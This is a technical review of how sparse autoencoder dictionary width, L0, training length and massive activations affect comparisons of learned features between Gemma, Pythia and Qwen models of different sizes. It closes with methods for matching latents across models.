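| Assumed floor | Width exponent | Predicted error at 1,048,576 latents | Error at unlimited width |
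|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

A third width helps less than expected. The first two curves are only 0.02 apart at a million latents, and a small training problem could cause a difference that large.

Three layers in each model have SAEs of up to seven widths, which let Zaher and colleagues fit the floor as well. At the three 2B layers, the exponent ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 without a floor and from 0.38 to 0.40 with one. With the floor included, the layers gained from extra width at nearly the same rate and differed mainly in their floors, though without it their gains had seemed to differ by a factor of two. The same could be true of models of different sizes, including the GPT-4 series.

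Zaher and colleagues plot the exponents for the 2B and 9B models but don't list the values. In both models, the exponent starts high, drops in the middle layers and peaks at about five-sixths of the network's depth, where it differs from GPT-4's value of 0.181 by roughly 0.03. So there is no sign of a large difference between the two models at that depth.

The Gemma exponents are less similar to GPT-4's than they look, because GPT-4's 0.181 comes from a fit with a floor and the Gemma values come from fits without one. Fitting the GPT-4 law's values at 16K and 65K latents without a floor gives an exponent of only about 0.10. When both fits include a floor, the Gemma 2B layers have exponents of about 0.39, more than twice GPT-4's. This agrees with the finding that width helps less in larger models, but the SAE designs, training budgets and model families also differ.

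### Why some layers gain less from width

Zaher and colleagues think the exponent and the floor depend on the shape of the set of activations at a layer. They treat this set as a manifold, a surface that may bend through the high-dimensional activation space. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which an activation can move while staying on the surface. Its curvature is how quickly the surface bends away from a flat approximation.

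They estimated both from the distances between neighbouring activations, using 50,000 activations per layer. For curvature, they fitted a flat patch to each activation's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest. If the larger patch leaves more of the variation unexplained, the surface is curved.

Layers with higher curvature had lower exponents. Curvature alone explained 98% of the variance between layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. Curvature also changes steadily with depth, so the researchers held out whole blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their exponents from the rest. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together explained 83% of the variance in the 2B model and 96% in the 9B model. The best formula based on depth alone explained 18% in the 9B model and did worse than guessing the average in the 2B model.

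That is good evidence that geometry carries information beyond a layer's position, though the two remain hard to separate. After the researchers fitted either geometry or a flexible depth curve, the other didn't help predict the residuals in unseen layers.

The relationship also carried over between the models. A formula fitted to the 2B layers explained 93% of the variance across the 9B layers, and one fitted to the 9B layers explained 98% across the 2B layers, without adjustment for model size. Two sizes from one family are too few to establish that this holds more widely, but if it does, a larger model needs a wider dictionary at a given layer only to the extent that its activations have a different geometry there.

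To separate the effects of intrinsic dimension and curvature, the researchers built 150 artificial manifolds in a 128-dimensional space and varied the two properties independently. On each manifold, they trained TopK SAEs with $k = 32$ and 256 to 4,096 latents, using the same stopping rule at every width. Intrinsic dimension explained 82% of the variance in how fast error fell with width, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature better predicted the error that remained at the largest width, explaining 51% of the variance compared with 23% for intrinsic dimension. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

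These percentages leave out manifolds with six dimensions or fewer because 32 active latents can cover all the directions they need. A flat patch of a $d$-dimensional surface has $d$ directions, and following its bend can take up to $d(d+1)/2$ more. That makes 27 directions for $d = 6$ but 35 for $d = 7$, where 32 latents can't cover all of the bend, which helps explain the floor. The six Gemma layers with SAEs of several widths have intrinsic dimensions of about 15 to 26, which would take 135 to 377 directions, far more than an L0 of 50 provides. Their fitted floors rose with both dimension and curvature in each model, but three layers per model is very little data.

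Zaher and colleagues argue that this leftover error would remain even in an infinitely wide dictionary, but an SAE with a latent for every possible activation would have no error. In their conclusion, they say more cautiously that extra width removes the error only slowly over the range of widths anyone can train. The distinction hardly matters for practical comparisons, which are limited to that range.

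### What the remaining error consists of

Gao and colleagues suggest that part of the floor may be unstructured noise in the activations. Zaher and colleagues report that Gao's group tested this by training SAEs on random noise with as many dimensions as GPT-2 Small's activations. The width exponent was 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for the real activations, so even a modest amount of noise would look like a floor over any practical range of widths.

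In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) trained a linear map to predict an SAE's error vector on each token, $x - \hat{x}$, from the activation $x$. They used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. If an SAE lacks a latent for some feature, the error contains that feature's direction, and a linear map should be able to recover it from $x$. They called the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE.

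In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, widening the dictionary at a fixed L0 reduced only the linear error and left the nonlinear error roughly constant. Raising L0 did reduce the nonlinear error. Wider SAEs also mostly failed on the same tokens as narrower ones, which suggests that some contexts are hard at any available width.

Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The one trained on nonlinear error reconstructed its data less well, and its latents were less interpretable, as expected if nonlinear error contains fewer features still to be learned. But nonlinear error still raised the subject model's prediction loss in proportion to its size.

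If a larger model's SAE has a higher FVU than the smaller model's and most of the difference is linear error, the dictionary is probably too narrow, and widening it should help. If most of the difference is nonlinear error, raising L0 is a better option. The regression takes little compute, but it needs many more tokens than the model has dimensions. Engels and colleagues used 150,000 tokens.

### When extra latents don't find new features

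A wider dictionary can lower the error without finding more features. Some features may be manifolds. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Two directions are enough to describe the circle, but an SAE under sparsity pressure can do slightly better by "tiling" it with many latents, each active on a short arc.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of dividing a fixed number of latents among features. If feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens and its loss with $n_i$ latents is $L_i(n_i)$, the best division minimises

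$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = M$$

Suppose a circular feature is present on 10% of tokens, and one more latent would lower its loss on those tokens by 0.002. The average loss over all tokens would fall by 0.0002. A latent for a feature present on one token in 10,000 might remove that feature's entire loss of 1, but the average loss would fall by only 0.0001. The SAE therefore reaches a lower loss by adding another latent to the circle, and the rare feature stays undiscovered.

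Whether this continues as the dictionary grows depends on two rates. Let the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature be proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, and let the loss on each manifold fall as $n^{-b}$. If $b$ is larger than $a$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width. If $b$ is smaller, the number found grows only as

$$M^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$$

and the share of latents that find something new shrinks towards zero. In one simulation with $b$ well below $a$, the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed only one latent. An SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features and spent almost all the other latents on the manifold.

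Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. When they trained SAEs on spheres with six to eight dimensions, $b$ was about 0.05, and the SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents on higher-dimensional spheres. But every point on those spheres is the same distance from the centre, as if the feature always had the same strength. When the strength varied, which they consider more realistic, tiling stopped at about two latents per dimension, or about 14 for a seven-dimensional feature.

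They infer that $a$ is 0.5 to 0.7 from how quickly latent frequencies fall off in Gemma Scope, where they measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. But by their own definition the slope should equal $-(1+a)$, which would make $a$ negative, so their estimate doesn't settle the matter.

They also looked for direct signs of tiling in Gemma 2 2B. If 24 latents are spaced evenly around a circle, each has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with its neighbours, so heavy tiling of a simple shape should produce many near-identical directions. In some Gemma Scope SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a nearest neighbour more similar than that. In the one SAE they examined closely, the nearest neighbour of each such latent was dead. This makes heavy tiling of circles unlikely in that model. Latents tiling a higher-dimensional manifold would be further apart, so the test could miss them.

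Tiling would affect a comparison between models if a larger model had more manifolds, or more complicated ones. Its dictionary might need many more latents to match the small model's error, even if it didn't represent many more features. A researcher who reads the required width as a feature count would overstate the difference in the number of features between the models.

### How undertrained dictionaries imitate an effect of scale

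All these estimates assume that the SAEs have finished training. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew with the number of latents $M$, roughly as $M^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 Small and $M^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. An SAE with 64 times as many latents therefore needs about 12 to 15 times as many tokens. They note that this pattern must eventually break, because the training signal per latent would otherwise shrink towards zero. They left their 16-million-latent SAE out of the series trained to convergence because it would have needed too much compute.

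Gemma Scope's training budgets grow more slowly than this. Zaher and colleagues estimate that if 4 billion tokens are enough for a 16K SAE, a 1M SAE needs about 60 billion. The released 1M SAEs were trained on 16 billion, roughly a quarter of that. On the same assumptions, the 8 billion tokens used for the intermediate widths are about 81% of what a 65K SAE needs and 52% of what a 131K SAE needs.

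This biases the comparison between the two Gemma models, because at most layers the wider SAE has 65K latents in the 2B model and 131K in the 9B model. The 9B model's wider SAEs are probably further from convergence, which raises their error and lowers the fitted exponent. The convergence exponent comes from TopK SAEs on GPT-4, so the percentages are rough, but the direction of the bias is clear. Undertraining at the widest settings also flattens the end of the error curve, which can look like an error floor in a fit.

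If a large model's SAE is slightly undertrained, the model can appear to need a much wider SAE than it does. Suppose two models both follow the $k = 32$ law, and both have SAEs with 131,072 latents. The small model's SAE has converged, with an error of 0.42. The large model's SAE stopped early, with an error 5% higher, at 0.44. A fully trained SAE on either model would reach 0.44 with only about 75,000 latents, so the researcher would conclude that the large model needs about 75% more latents than the small one, even though both need the same number.

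Both models' SAEs may not be equally close to convergence after training on the same number of tokens. The two published exponents don't show how the required token budget changes with model size at a fixed width. Gao and colleagues found that the highest learning rate at which training converged fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, so a rate tuned on a narrow dictionary may be too high for a wide one.

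The most direct check is to keep training and see whether the error still falls. In their artificial experiment, Zaher and colleagues tested each SAE on fresh data every 500 steps and counted it as converged once its error improved by less than 1% over four tests in a row. If researchers apply the same rule of this kind to both models and record the error at half the final training budget and again at the end, they can see whether the gap between the models is still closing when training stops.

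## Choosing what to hold equal across model sizes

A comparison between two models involves four settings, a width and an L0 for each. Suppose a researcher has chosen a dictionary for Gemma 3 270M and needs a matching one for Gemma 3 27B. The researcher needs two rules to choose the larger model's width and L0, each specifying what should stay the same when the model changes.

The simplest rules use only the settings and the models' hidden sizes, 640 and 5,376, which differ by a factor of 8.4. In the formulas, $k$ is L0, and the subscripts $s$ and $l$ refer to the small and large models.

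| Rule | Formula | 270M | 27B | What then differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width | $M_s = M_l$ | 16,384 latents | 16,384 latents | Expansion factor: 25.6 and 3.0 |
| Equal expansion factor | $M_s/d_s = M_l/d_l$ | 10,240 latents | 86,016 latents | Width, by a factor of 8.4 |
| Equal L0 | $k_s = k_l$ | 50 | 50 | L0 as a share of hidden size: 7.8% and 0.9% |
| Equal L0 relative to hidden size | $k_s/d_s = k_l/d_l$ | 50 | 420 | L0, by a factor of 8.4 |

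### Equal width or equal expansion factor

With equal width, the researcher searches the same number of latents in each model. This matters for any score based on the best latent for a concept, because a larger set of latents is more likely to contain a good match by chance. Equal width is fair if both models have about the same number of features, or if the dictionary is wide enough for either. Otherwise the dictionary captures a smaller share of the larger model's features, and features can seem to disappear with scale.

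*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) defends identical settings, arguing that absolute feature counts depend on dictionary size but that relative differences are still meaningful when networks are analysed in the same way. Its test used small networks with 64 hidden neurons and dictionaries from half to 16 times that size. With enough sparsity pressure, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. Once the count levels off, width no longer affects it, so this result supports equal width only where the dictionary is already wide enough for both networks. A dictionary of 16,384 latents may be far from wide enough for Gemma 3 27B.

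McDougall and colleagues used equal widths throughout Gemma Scope 2. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) did the same for three base models, training 90 SAEs with 16,384 latents each at six sparsity levels. A dictionary trained jointly on both models necessarily has a single width.

An equal expansion factor is fair if the number of features grows in proportion to hidden size. It gives each model the same number of learned directions per dimension. But there is no direct evidence that the number of features grows in that proportion, and hidden size is partly an architectural choice. If the larger model has fewer than 8.4 times as many features, its dictionary has more spare latents, and feature splitting can be mistaken for a richer set of features. *Qwen-Scope* uses an equal expansion factor for its dense models, and Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations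 Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, gave ten models dictionaries four times their hidden size.

Equal expansion also makes the larger model's SAE harder to train. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) varied how many of an SAE's training activations were unique. With 1.28 billion training tokens, doubling the width roughly doubled the number of unique activations beyond which adding more didn't help. If that holds over larger steps, the 86,016-latent dictionary needs about eight times as many unique activations as the 10,240-latent one, and training both on the same number of tokens would leave the larger one undertrained.

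Choosing between equal width and equal expansion can change a measured share by a factor of about two. Cho and colleagues trained SAEs of four widths on GPT-2 Small and found that the share of single-token latents grew roughly as $M^{0.3}$, from 0.8% at an expansion factor of 4 to 1.48% at 32. Suppose the same exponent holds for both Gemma 3 models. Moving the 27B model from equal width to equal expansion makes its SAE 8.4 times wider, which multiplies its share by $8.4^{0.3}$, or about 1.9. If the 27B model's share is 70% of the 270M model's at equal width, it becomes 132% at equal expansion, so the share appears to rise with model size instead of falling. The share still falls at equal expansion only if the 27B model's share is below 53% of the 270M model's at equal width.

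### Equal L0, or L0 in proportion to hidden size

Equal L0 is fair if a typical token involves the same number of features in both models. If the larger model has more features on each token, equal L0 will make its latents mix features together. Equal L0 also keeps the work of inspecting a token constant, since at an L0 of 50 there are 50 active latents to read in either model.

Holding both L0 and expansion equal also makes the average latent fire less often in the larger model. In the example, it fires on 0.49% of tokens in the 270M model and 0.06% in the 27B model. McDougall and colleagues found that latents that fire less often tend to score higher on an automated interpretability test. The larger model's latents could therefore look more interpretable even if both models represent features in the same way.

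Scaling L0 with hidden size avoids this. An L0 of 420 with 86,016 latents brings the average firing rate back to 0.49%. The rule assumes that the number of active features grows in proportion to hidden size. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) studied the token embeddings of small language models, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. They estimated that the number of active features rose less than proportionally with embedding size. Later layers of large models may behave differently. If the number grew with the square root of hidden size, for example, the 27B model would need an L0 of 145, not 420.

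An L0 of 420 is also well above any target in Gemma Scope 2. The closest available match is an L0 of 10 for the 270M model and 100 for the 27B model, which are 1.6% and 1.9% of their hidden sizes. An L0 of 10 may be too low to be useful.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) scales $k$ with hidden size so that active latents use a comparable fraction of each model's capacity. It reports that feature count rises with model size and concludes that larger models contain more parts to find. But more than 97% of the latents were in use in each of its four models. If the feature count is the number of latents in use, it can grow substantially only when the experimenter widens the dictionary, so it is weak evidence about the models themselves.

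### Equal quality

Another approach is to let the larger model's dictionary grow until it does its job equally well. There are four common measures of how well that is. One is FVU, and the other three use the model's prediction loss. Let $\ell$ be the ordinary loss, $\ell_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $\ell_{\text{zero}}$ the loss when zeros replace it. Let $C(\ell)$ be the compute needed to train a model of the same family to loss $\ell$. Then

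$$\text{delta loss} = \ell_{\text{SAE}} - \ell$$

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\ell_{\text{SAE}} - \ell}{\ell_{\text{zero}} - \ell}$$

$$\text{equivalent compute} = \frac{C(\ell_{\text{SAE}})}{C(\ell)}$$

The figures below are invented to show how these measures can disagree. The ordinary loss is 3.2 nats (the usual unit of loss) for the 270M model and 2.2 for the 27B model. Zeroing the activation raises both to 12.2. Loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, and every dictionary has an L0 of 50.

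| Model | Width | FVU | Delta loss | Loss recovered | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 16,384 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 98.9% | 54% |
| 27B | 16,384 | 0.26 | 0.125 | 98.8% | 33% |
| 27B | 65,536 | 0.23 | 0.111 | 98.9% | 37% |
| 27B | 262,144 | 0.21 | 0.100 | 99.0% | 41% |
| 27B | 1,048,576 | 0.20 | 0.091 | 99.1% | 44% |

The 27B model's dictionary needs 65,536 latents to match the 270M model's dictionary on loss recovered, 262,144 to match it on delta loss, and 1,048,576 to match it on FVU. Matching it on equivalent compute would require a delta loss of 0.069, which none of the four widths reaches.

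Matching FVU is fair if features account for the same fraction of the variance in both models. Gao and colleagues matched it when they found that larger models need more latents to reach the same error. Matching FVU removes differences in reconstruction accuracy, but it can require a dictionary so wide that the larger model's features split. It also doesn't determine a single dictionary, because the 27B model could reach an FVU of 0.20 with fewer latents and a higher L0. The researcher still has to fix either the number of latents or L0.

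Matching models on delta loss ignores errors that don't affect predictions. It also treats an extra 0.1 nats as equally serious in both models, although reducing loss by 0.1 nats is usually harder when loss is already lower. An error introduced halfway through the 27B model passes through about 30 later layers, compared with 8 in the 270M model, so it has more opportunities to grow or be corrected.

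Loss recovered is meant to put models on a common scale, which requires that zeroing the activation do comparable damage in each model. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the formula above, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still reports a version of it. But zeroing the residual stream removes almost everything the model has computed, so the denominator is very large and nearly every SAE scores well. In the table, the four 27B dictionaries score within 0.3 percentage points of one another, although delta loss is 37% higher for the narrowest than for the widest.

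This is how OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 could recover 98.2% of the loss and still leave the model performing like one trained with 10% of the compute. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.8 and zeroing adds 12 nats. An SAE that recovers 98.2% adds 1.8% of 12, or 0.22 nats, which raises the loss to 2.02. With the same exponent of −0.05, training a model to a loss of 2.02 would take about a tenth of the compute needed to reach 1.8.

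Equivalent compute, which Gao and colleagues proposed, is fair if losing a given fraction of training compute is equally serious at both sizes. It accounts for how improvements take more compute as loss falls. However, it requires knowing how loss depends on compute for that model family, and that relationship may not apply to the larger model if it was trained with a different recipe.

The losses that Delisle and Tan report give an approximate answer for Pythia. With an SAE in its middle layer, Pythia-6.9B had a loss of 3.20, slightly worse than the 3.19 of an unmodified Pythia-1.4B. All Pythia models trained on about the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. By this measure, adding the SAE raised the larger model's loss about as much as cutting its training compute by 80%. If zeroing the layer's activations added 10 nats to the loss, the same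 SAE would recover 97.6% of the loss.

Matching SAEs on quality doesn't guarantee that their latents are equally meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with ones whose encoder or decoder stayed at, or close to, its random starting values. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, but they were significantly better at sparse probing in only 21 and at changing a model's output by editing latents in only 20. With three training runs per condition, some of the other differences may be real but too small to detect. But the partly random SAEs scored close enough to the trained ones that a good score is weak evidence of good latents.

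### A few very large activations can dominate the error

Many language models produce extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first token. These massive activations can account for nearly all the variance at a layer. An SAE that reconstructs them well can have a very low FVU while reconstructing everything else poorly.

Delisle and Tan measured the effect in ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. They trained TopK SAEs with a $k$ of 64 on the middle layer of each, using 5 million tokens from Wikipedia. They also found the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most. Its share of the variance, $w_1$, was between 70% and 99.9%.

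FVU is a weighted average of the error along PC1 and the error in all other directions, which Delisle and Tan call content FVU:

$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so content FVU was close to total FVU divided by $1 - w_1$. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE left only 0.04% of the total variance unexplained but 33% of the variance outside PC1.

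$w_1$ varies between models, even within a family, so a rule based on total FVU is not safe. The table gives the results for Pythia.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82% | 0.020 | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-160M | 93% | 0.010 | 0.149 | 0.159 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 0.009 | 0.227 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 0.013 | 0.284 | 0.238 |

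From 70M to 1.4B, total FVU falls by more than half, while content FVU doubles, rising at every step even though the dictionaries widen with hidden size. Total FVU alone would make the larger model look easier to reconstruct. Delta loss falls and then more than doubles, so it follows neither trend throughout.

The same problem affects published dictionaries. Delisle and Tan tested 16K Gemma Scope SAEs halfway through Gemma 2 2B and 9B. One pair has total FVUs of 0.245 and 0.249, at L0s of 42 and 35. These two SAEs would match under an equal-FVU rule, but their content FVUs are 0.305 and 0.386.

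For Gemma 3, Delisle and Tan tested only the 1B model, where content FVU was typically 2.1 times the total. The ratios for the 270M and 27B models could be quite different. If $w_1$ were 30% in the smaller model and 70% in the larger, a total FVU of 0.20 in both would mean content FVUs of about 0.29 and 0.67.

Massive activations also mean that SAEs with equal L0 can have different numbers of latents left for everything else. On tokens with massive activations, SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with PC1. On ordinary tokens, the Pythia-1.4B SAE used about 1 latent this way, but the Qwen-2.5-7B SAE used 27. With the same $k$, the Qwen SAE therefore had only 37 latents left for everything else.

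Retraining an SAE affects rankings of important latents most. An SAE can reconstruct the first principal component (PC1) with one aligned latent, or with several partly aligned latents whose other components cancel out. Retraining produces a different combination, and switching off any latent in it does a lot of damage because the other components no longer cancel. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in an SAE trained from another random start. Comparing the top latents of a small and a large model could therefore show differences that retraining either SAE would also produce.

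Delisle and Tan offer two remedies. For an existing SAE, they exclude from the ranking any latent whose squared cosine similarity to PC1 is at least 0.01. This removed at most 4% of live latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 then had a match after retraining. For a new SAE, they subtract PC1 from the activations before training and add it back to the reconstruction. This reduced content FVU in every model they tested, by 0.8% to 33.9%, and reduced delta loss by up to 44%. Neither remedy made the dictionary as a whole much more reproducible, so they help mainly with rankings and error measurements.

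### What to settle before comparing quality scores

The way activations are scaled affects how much each token counts toward FVU. McDougall and colleagues divide all of a layer's activations by one number, which leaves FVU unchanged because the numerator and denominator change by the same factor. Gao and colleagues rescale every token's activation to the same length, so a token with a massive activation counts no more than any other. FVUs computed in these two ways therefore aren't comparable. When Delisle and Tan evaluated one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, content FVU was 10.9 times total FVU on the original activations but only 1.03 times on the rescaled ones.

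Filtering has a similar effect. *Qwen-Scope* removed activations of extreme length before training. On unfiltered text, one of its layer 7 dictionaries for Qwen3 8B had an FVU of 1.02, slightly worse than guessing the mean. Removing the largest 0.8% of activations lowered the FVU to 0.24.

The layers should be at the same relative depth, because PC1's share of variance varies greatly between layers of the same model. In Pythia-160M, it is 10% after the first of 12 layers, 93% after the fifth and 45% after the eleventh. Even at the same relative depth, $w_1$ may differ between the two models, so the researcher should check it in both.

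The comparison should also use the same text and passage length for both models. When Delisle and Tan increased the passage length from 128 to 2,049 tokens in evaluating a published SAE for Pythia-160M, total FVU rose from 0.024 to 0.119, while content FVU fell slightly, from 0.194 to 0.178. Total FVU rose because PC1, which is easily reconstructed, fell from 88% to 33% of the variance.

Leaving out first tokens helps in some models but not others. It reduced PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B. McDougall and colleagues exclude special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text, from their evaluations. Delisle and Tan did the same for Gemma 3 1B and still found the 2.1-fold gap. It is safer to report content FVU for both models, whichever tokens the evaluation leaves out.

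### Equal description length

Width and L0 both affect how much information an SAE's output contains, so a single measure of information could replace them. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the SAE as a code for sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the sender has to give its strength, which takes $B$ bits, and its position in the dictionary, which takes $\log_2 M$ bits. The description length per token is therefore at most about

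$$\text{DL} \approx L_0\,(B + \log_2 M)$$

For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7-bit strengths, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 activation values directly at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token text would need only one active latent, but its position alone would take 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, which seems to come from multiplying by 7 where their formula adds 7. Adding 7 gives 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE's 1,405.

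The formula slightly overstates the number of bits needed because the order of the active latents doesn't matter. Naming a set of 50 takes about 486 bits with 16,384 latents and 686 bits with 262,144. Adding 7 bits for each latent's strength brings the totals to 836 and 1,036 bits. Lowering the L0 of the 262,144-latent dictionary for Gemma 3 27B from 50 to about 40 would bring its total down to 836 bits, the same as the 16,384-latent dictionary for the 270M model.

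Equal description length makes only a modest correction to equal L0, because the number of bits needed to identify an active latent grows with the logarithm of the dictionary's width. It removes the advantage that a wider dictionary gets from passing on more information per active latent. The rule is fair if a typical activation is equally complicated in both models, but the comparison is often meant to find out whether that is true. An 836-bit description is 19% as long as the 270M model's raw activation at 7 bits per value, but 2% as long as the 27B model's.

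Ayonrinde and colleagues propose fixing an acceptable error and choosing, among the dictionaries that achieve it, the one with the shortest description. They don't propose making description lengths equal across models. A researcher could apply their rule to each model at the same content FVU and compare the two lengths, which would measure complexity instead of assuming it is equal. Under the formula, going from 65,536 to 262,144 latents increases the description of each active latent from 23 to 25 bits, so the wider dictionary gives a shorter total description only if it cuts the L0 needed by more than 8%.

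This rule also discourages some feature splitting. Suppose two features each occur on 10% of tokens. An SAE can have one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". Three latents always give a lower L0. If the features are independent, so that 1% of tokens have both, three latents take 0.95 bits per token, slightly more than the 0.94 for two. If 8% of tokens have both, three latents take only 0.69 bits. The rule therefore allows a combined latent only when the combination is common enough.

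The evidence that choosing the SAE with the shortest description gives better dictionaries comes from images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same error, the one with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes. Wider, sparser SAEs had latents for nearly whole digits, and narrower, denser ones had latents for small fragments. No one has tested whether the rule works as well for language models, or equally well at different sizes.

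### Comparing whole curves

All these rules choose one dictionary for each model from a range of possible widths and L0s. A researcher can instead measure the quantity of interest across the range and check whether the conclusion depends on which dictionaries are chosen.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) corrects an earlier interpretation by testing several expansion factors on each model. It studies an SAE that scores latents by cosine similarity. The earlier interpretation was that this SAE's advantage over an ordinary SAE in sparse probing depended on dictionary size. The researchers trained SAEs for Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B at expansion factors of 4, 8 and 16, with three random starts for each combination. The average advantage was 9.4%, 8.9% and 7.9% at the three expansion factors, a difference within the noise. Across the three models it was 5.3%, 11.7% and 9.2%. Model size therefore mattered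 more than expansion factor, though the advantage didn't rise steadily with model size. With only one expansion factor per model, the researchers couldn't have separated the two effects.

For the two Gemma 3 models, Gemma Scope 2 already provides most of this grid, with 12 combinations of width and L0 at each of the four selected depths. The researcher can plot the same measurements against width, expansion factor and content FVU. The two models' expansion factors overlap only between 26 and 195, and no value appears in both, so comparing the models at equal expansion factor requires interpolation.

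If the 27B curve stays on the same side of the 270M curve in every plot, the direction of the difference doesn't depend on the rule, though its size still might. If the curves cross or switch sides, the claim holds only under a stated rule. For instance, "single-token latents are rarer in the larger model at equal width" could be true even if the claim without "at equal width" is false.

Training a grid from scratch takes a lot of compute. Twelve combinations on two models, with three random starts each, would require 72 SAEs. A grid also can't fix problems shared by all its dictionaries, such as an L0 that is too low throughout.

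### Matching the rule to the question

No rule is accepted as standard for comparing SAEs across model sizes. McDougall and colleagues note that there isn't even a consensus on how to measure the quality of a single SAE. The research question is therefore the best guide to what to hold equal.

| Research question | Defensible rule |
|---|---|
| Do both models represent a particular feature? | No equal setting needed: use a wide, well-trained dictionary for each model at its own workable L0, and check any absence with a linear probe |
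| What would a person find by inspecting a fixed number of latents? | Equal width and equal L0 |
| Does the share of some kind of latent change with model size? | Whole curves, with results at both equal width and equal expansion factor |
| Are the larger model's latents more interpretable? | Equal average firing rate ($L_0/M$), or a comparison of latents that fire equally often |
| How many more latents does the larger model need? | Equal content FVU, repeated at several L0s |
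| Does the SAE preserve each model's abilities equally well? | Equal equivalent compute, or equal delta loss if the compute curve is unknown |
| Is a typical activation more complicated in the larger model? | Shortest description length for each model at equal content FVU |

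## Matching features between models of different sizes

Researchers with a dictionary for each model often want to know whether the two contain the same features. Within one model, they can check this using the cosine similarity between latents' directions. Cosine similarity is undefined between Gemma 3 270M and 27B, because the directions have 640 entries in the smaller model and 5,376 in the larger one.

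Latents from two models can't be matched by comparing their directions, even when the models have the same hidden size. Qwen3 1.7B and 30B-A3B both have a hidden size of 2,048, but each learned its own directions during training. Their latents for French text could be at right angles even if they activate on exactly the same words.

### Pairing latents by when they fire

The usual substitute compares latents by their activations on the same text:

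1. Run both models on the text and record how strongly every latent fires on every token.
2. Correlate each latent in one dictionary with each latent in the other.
3. Pair each latent with the one it correlates with most strongly.
4. Score the pairs, for example by counting those above a chosen correlation.

If latent $i$ of the small model has activation $a_i(t)$ on token $t$, and latent $j$ of the large model has activation $b_j(t)$, their correlation is

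$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (a_i(t) - \bar{a}_i)(b_j(t) - \bar{b}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_i(t) - \bar{a}_i)^2 \,\sum_t (b_j(t) - \bar{b}_j)^2}}$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{b}_j$ are averages over all tokens. Hidden size doesn't appear in the formula.

Both models have to divide the text into the same tokens. Models in one family usually do, but models from different developers often don't. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) handles differing tokens by extending a window of tokens in each model until both windows cover the same stretch of text.

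Matching features in wider dictionaries takes more text. At an L0 of 50, the average latent in a dictionary of 16,384 fires on about 69 of 22,500 tokens. In a dictionary of 262,144, it fires on about 4, and a correlation based on 4 tokens means very little. If the larger model has the wider dictionary, its latents will look unmatched when the text is too short.

### What unequal widths do to the pairs

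Suppose two models both represent French, law and mathematics. The small model's dictionary has one latent for each. The large model's dictionary is wider, so it splits mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics. Those three latents each fire on a different 3% of tokens, and the small model's mathematics latent fires on all 9%. The French and law latents match perfectly, but if every latent has a strength of 1 when it fires, the mathematics latent has a correlation of only 0.56 with each of the three.

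| Pairing rule | Small model's latents matched | Large model's latents matched |
|---|---|---|
| Many-to-one, correlation of at least 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| One-to-one, at least 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| One-to-one, at least 0.7 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

The models represent the same subjects, but one-to-one pairing gives 60% or 40% agreement for the large model. When one dictionary has 16,384 latents and the other has 131,072, the difference in width alone limits one-to-one matches to 12.5% of the wider dictionary.

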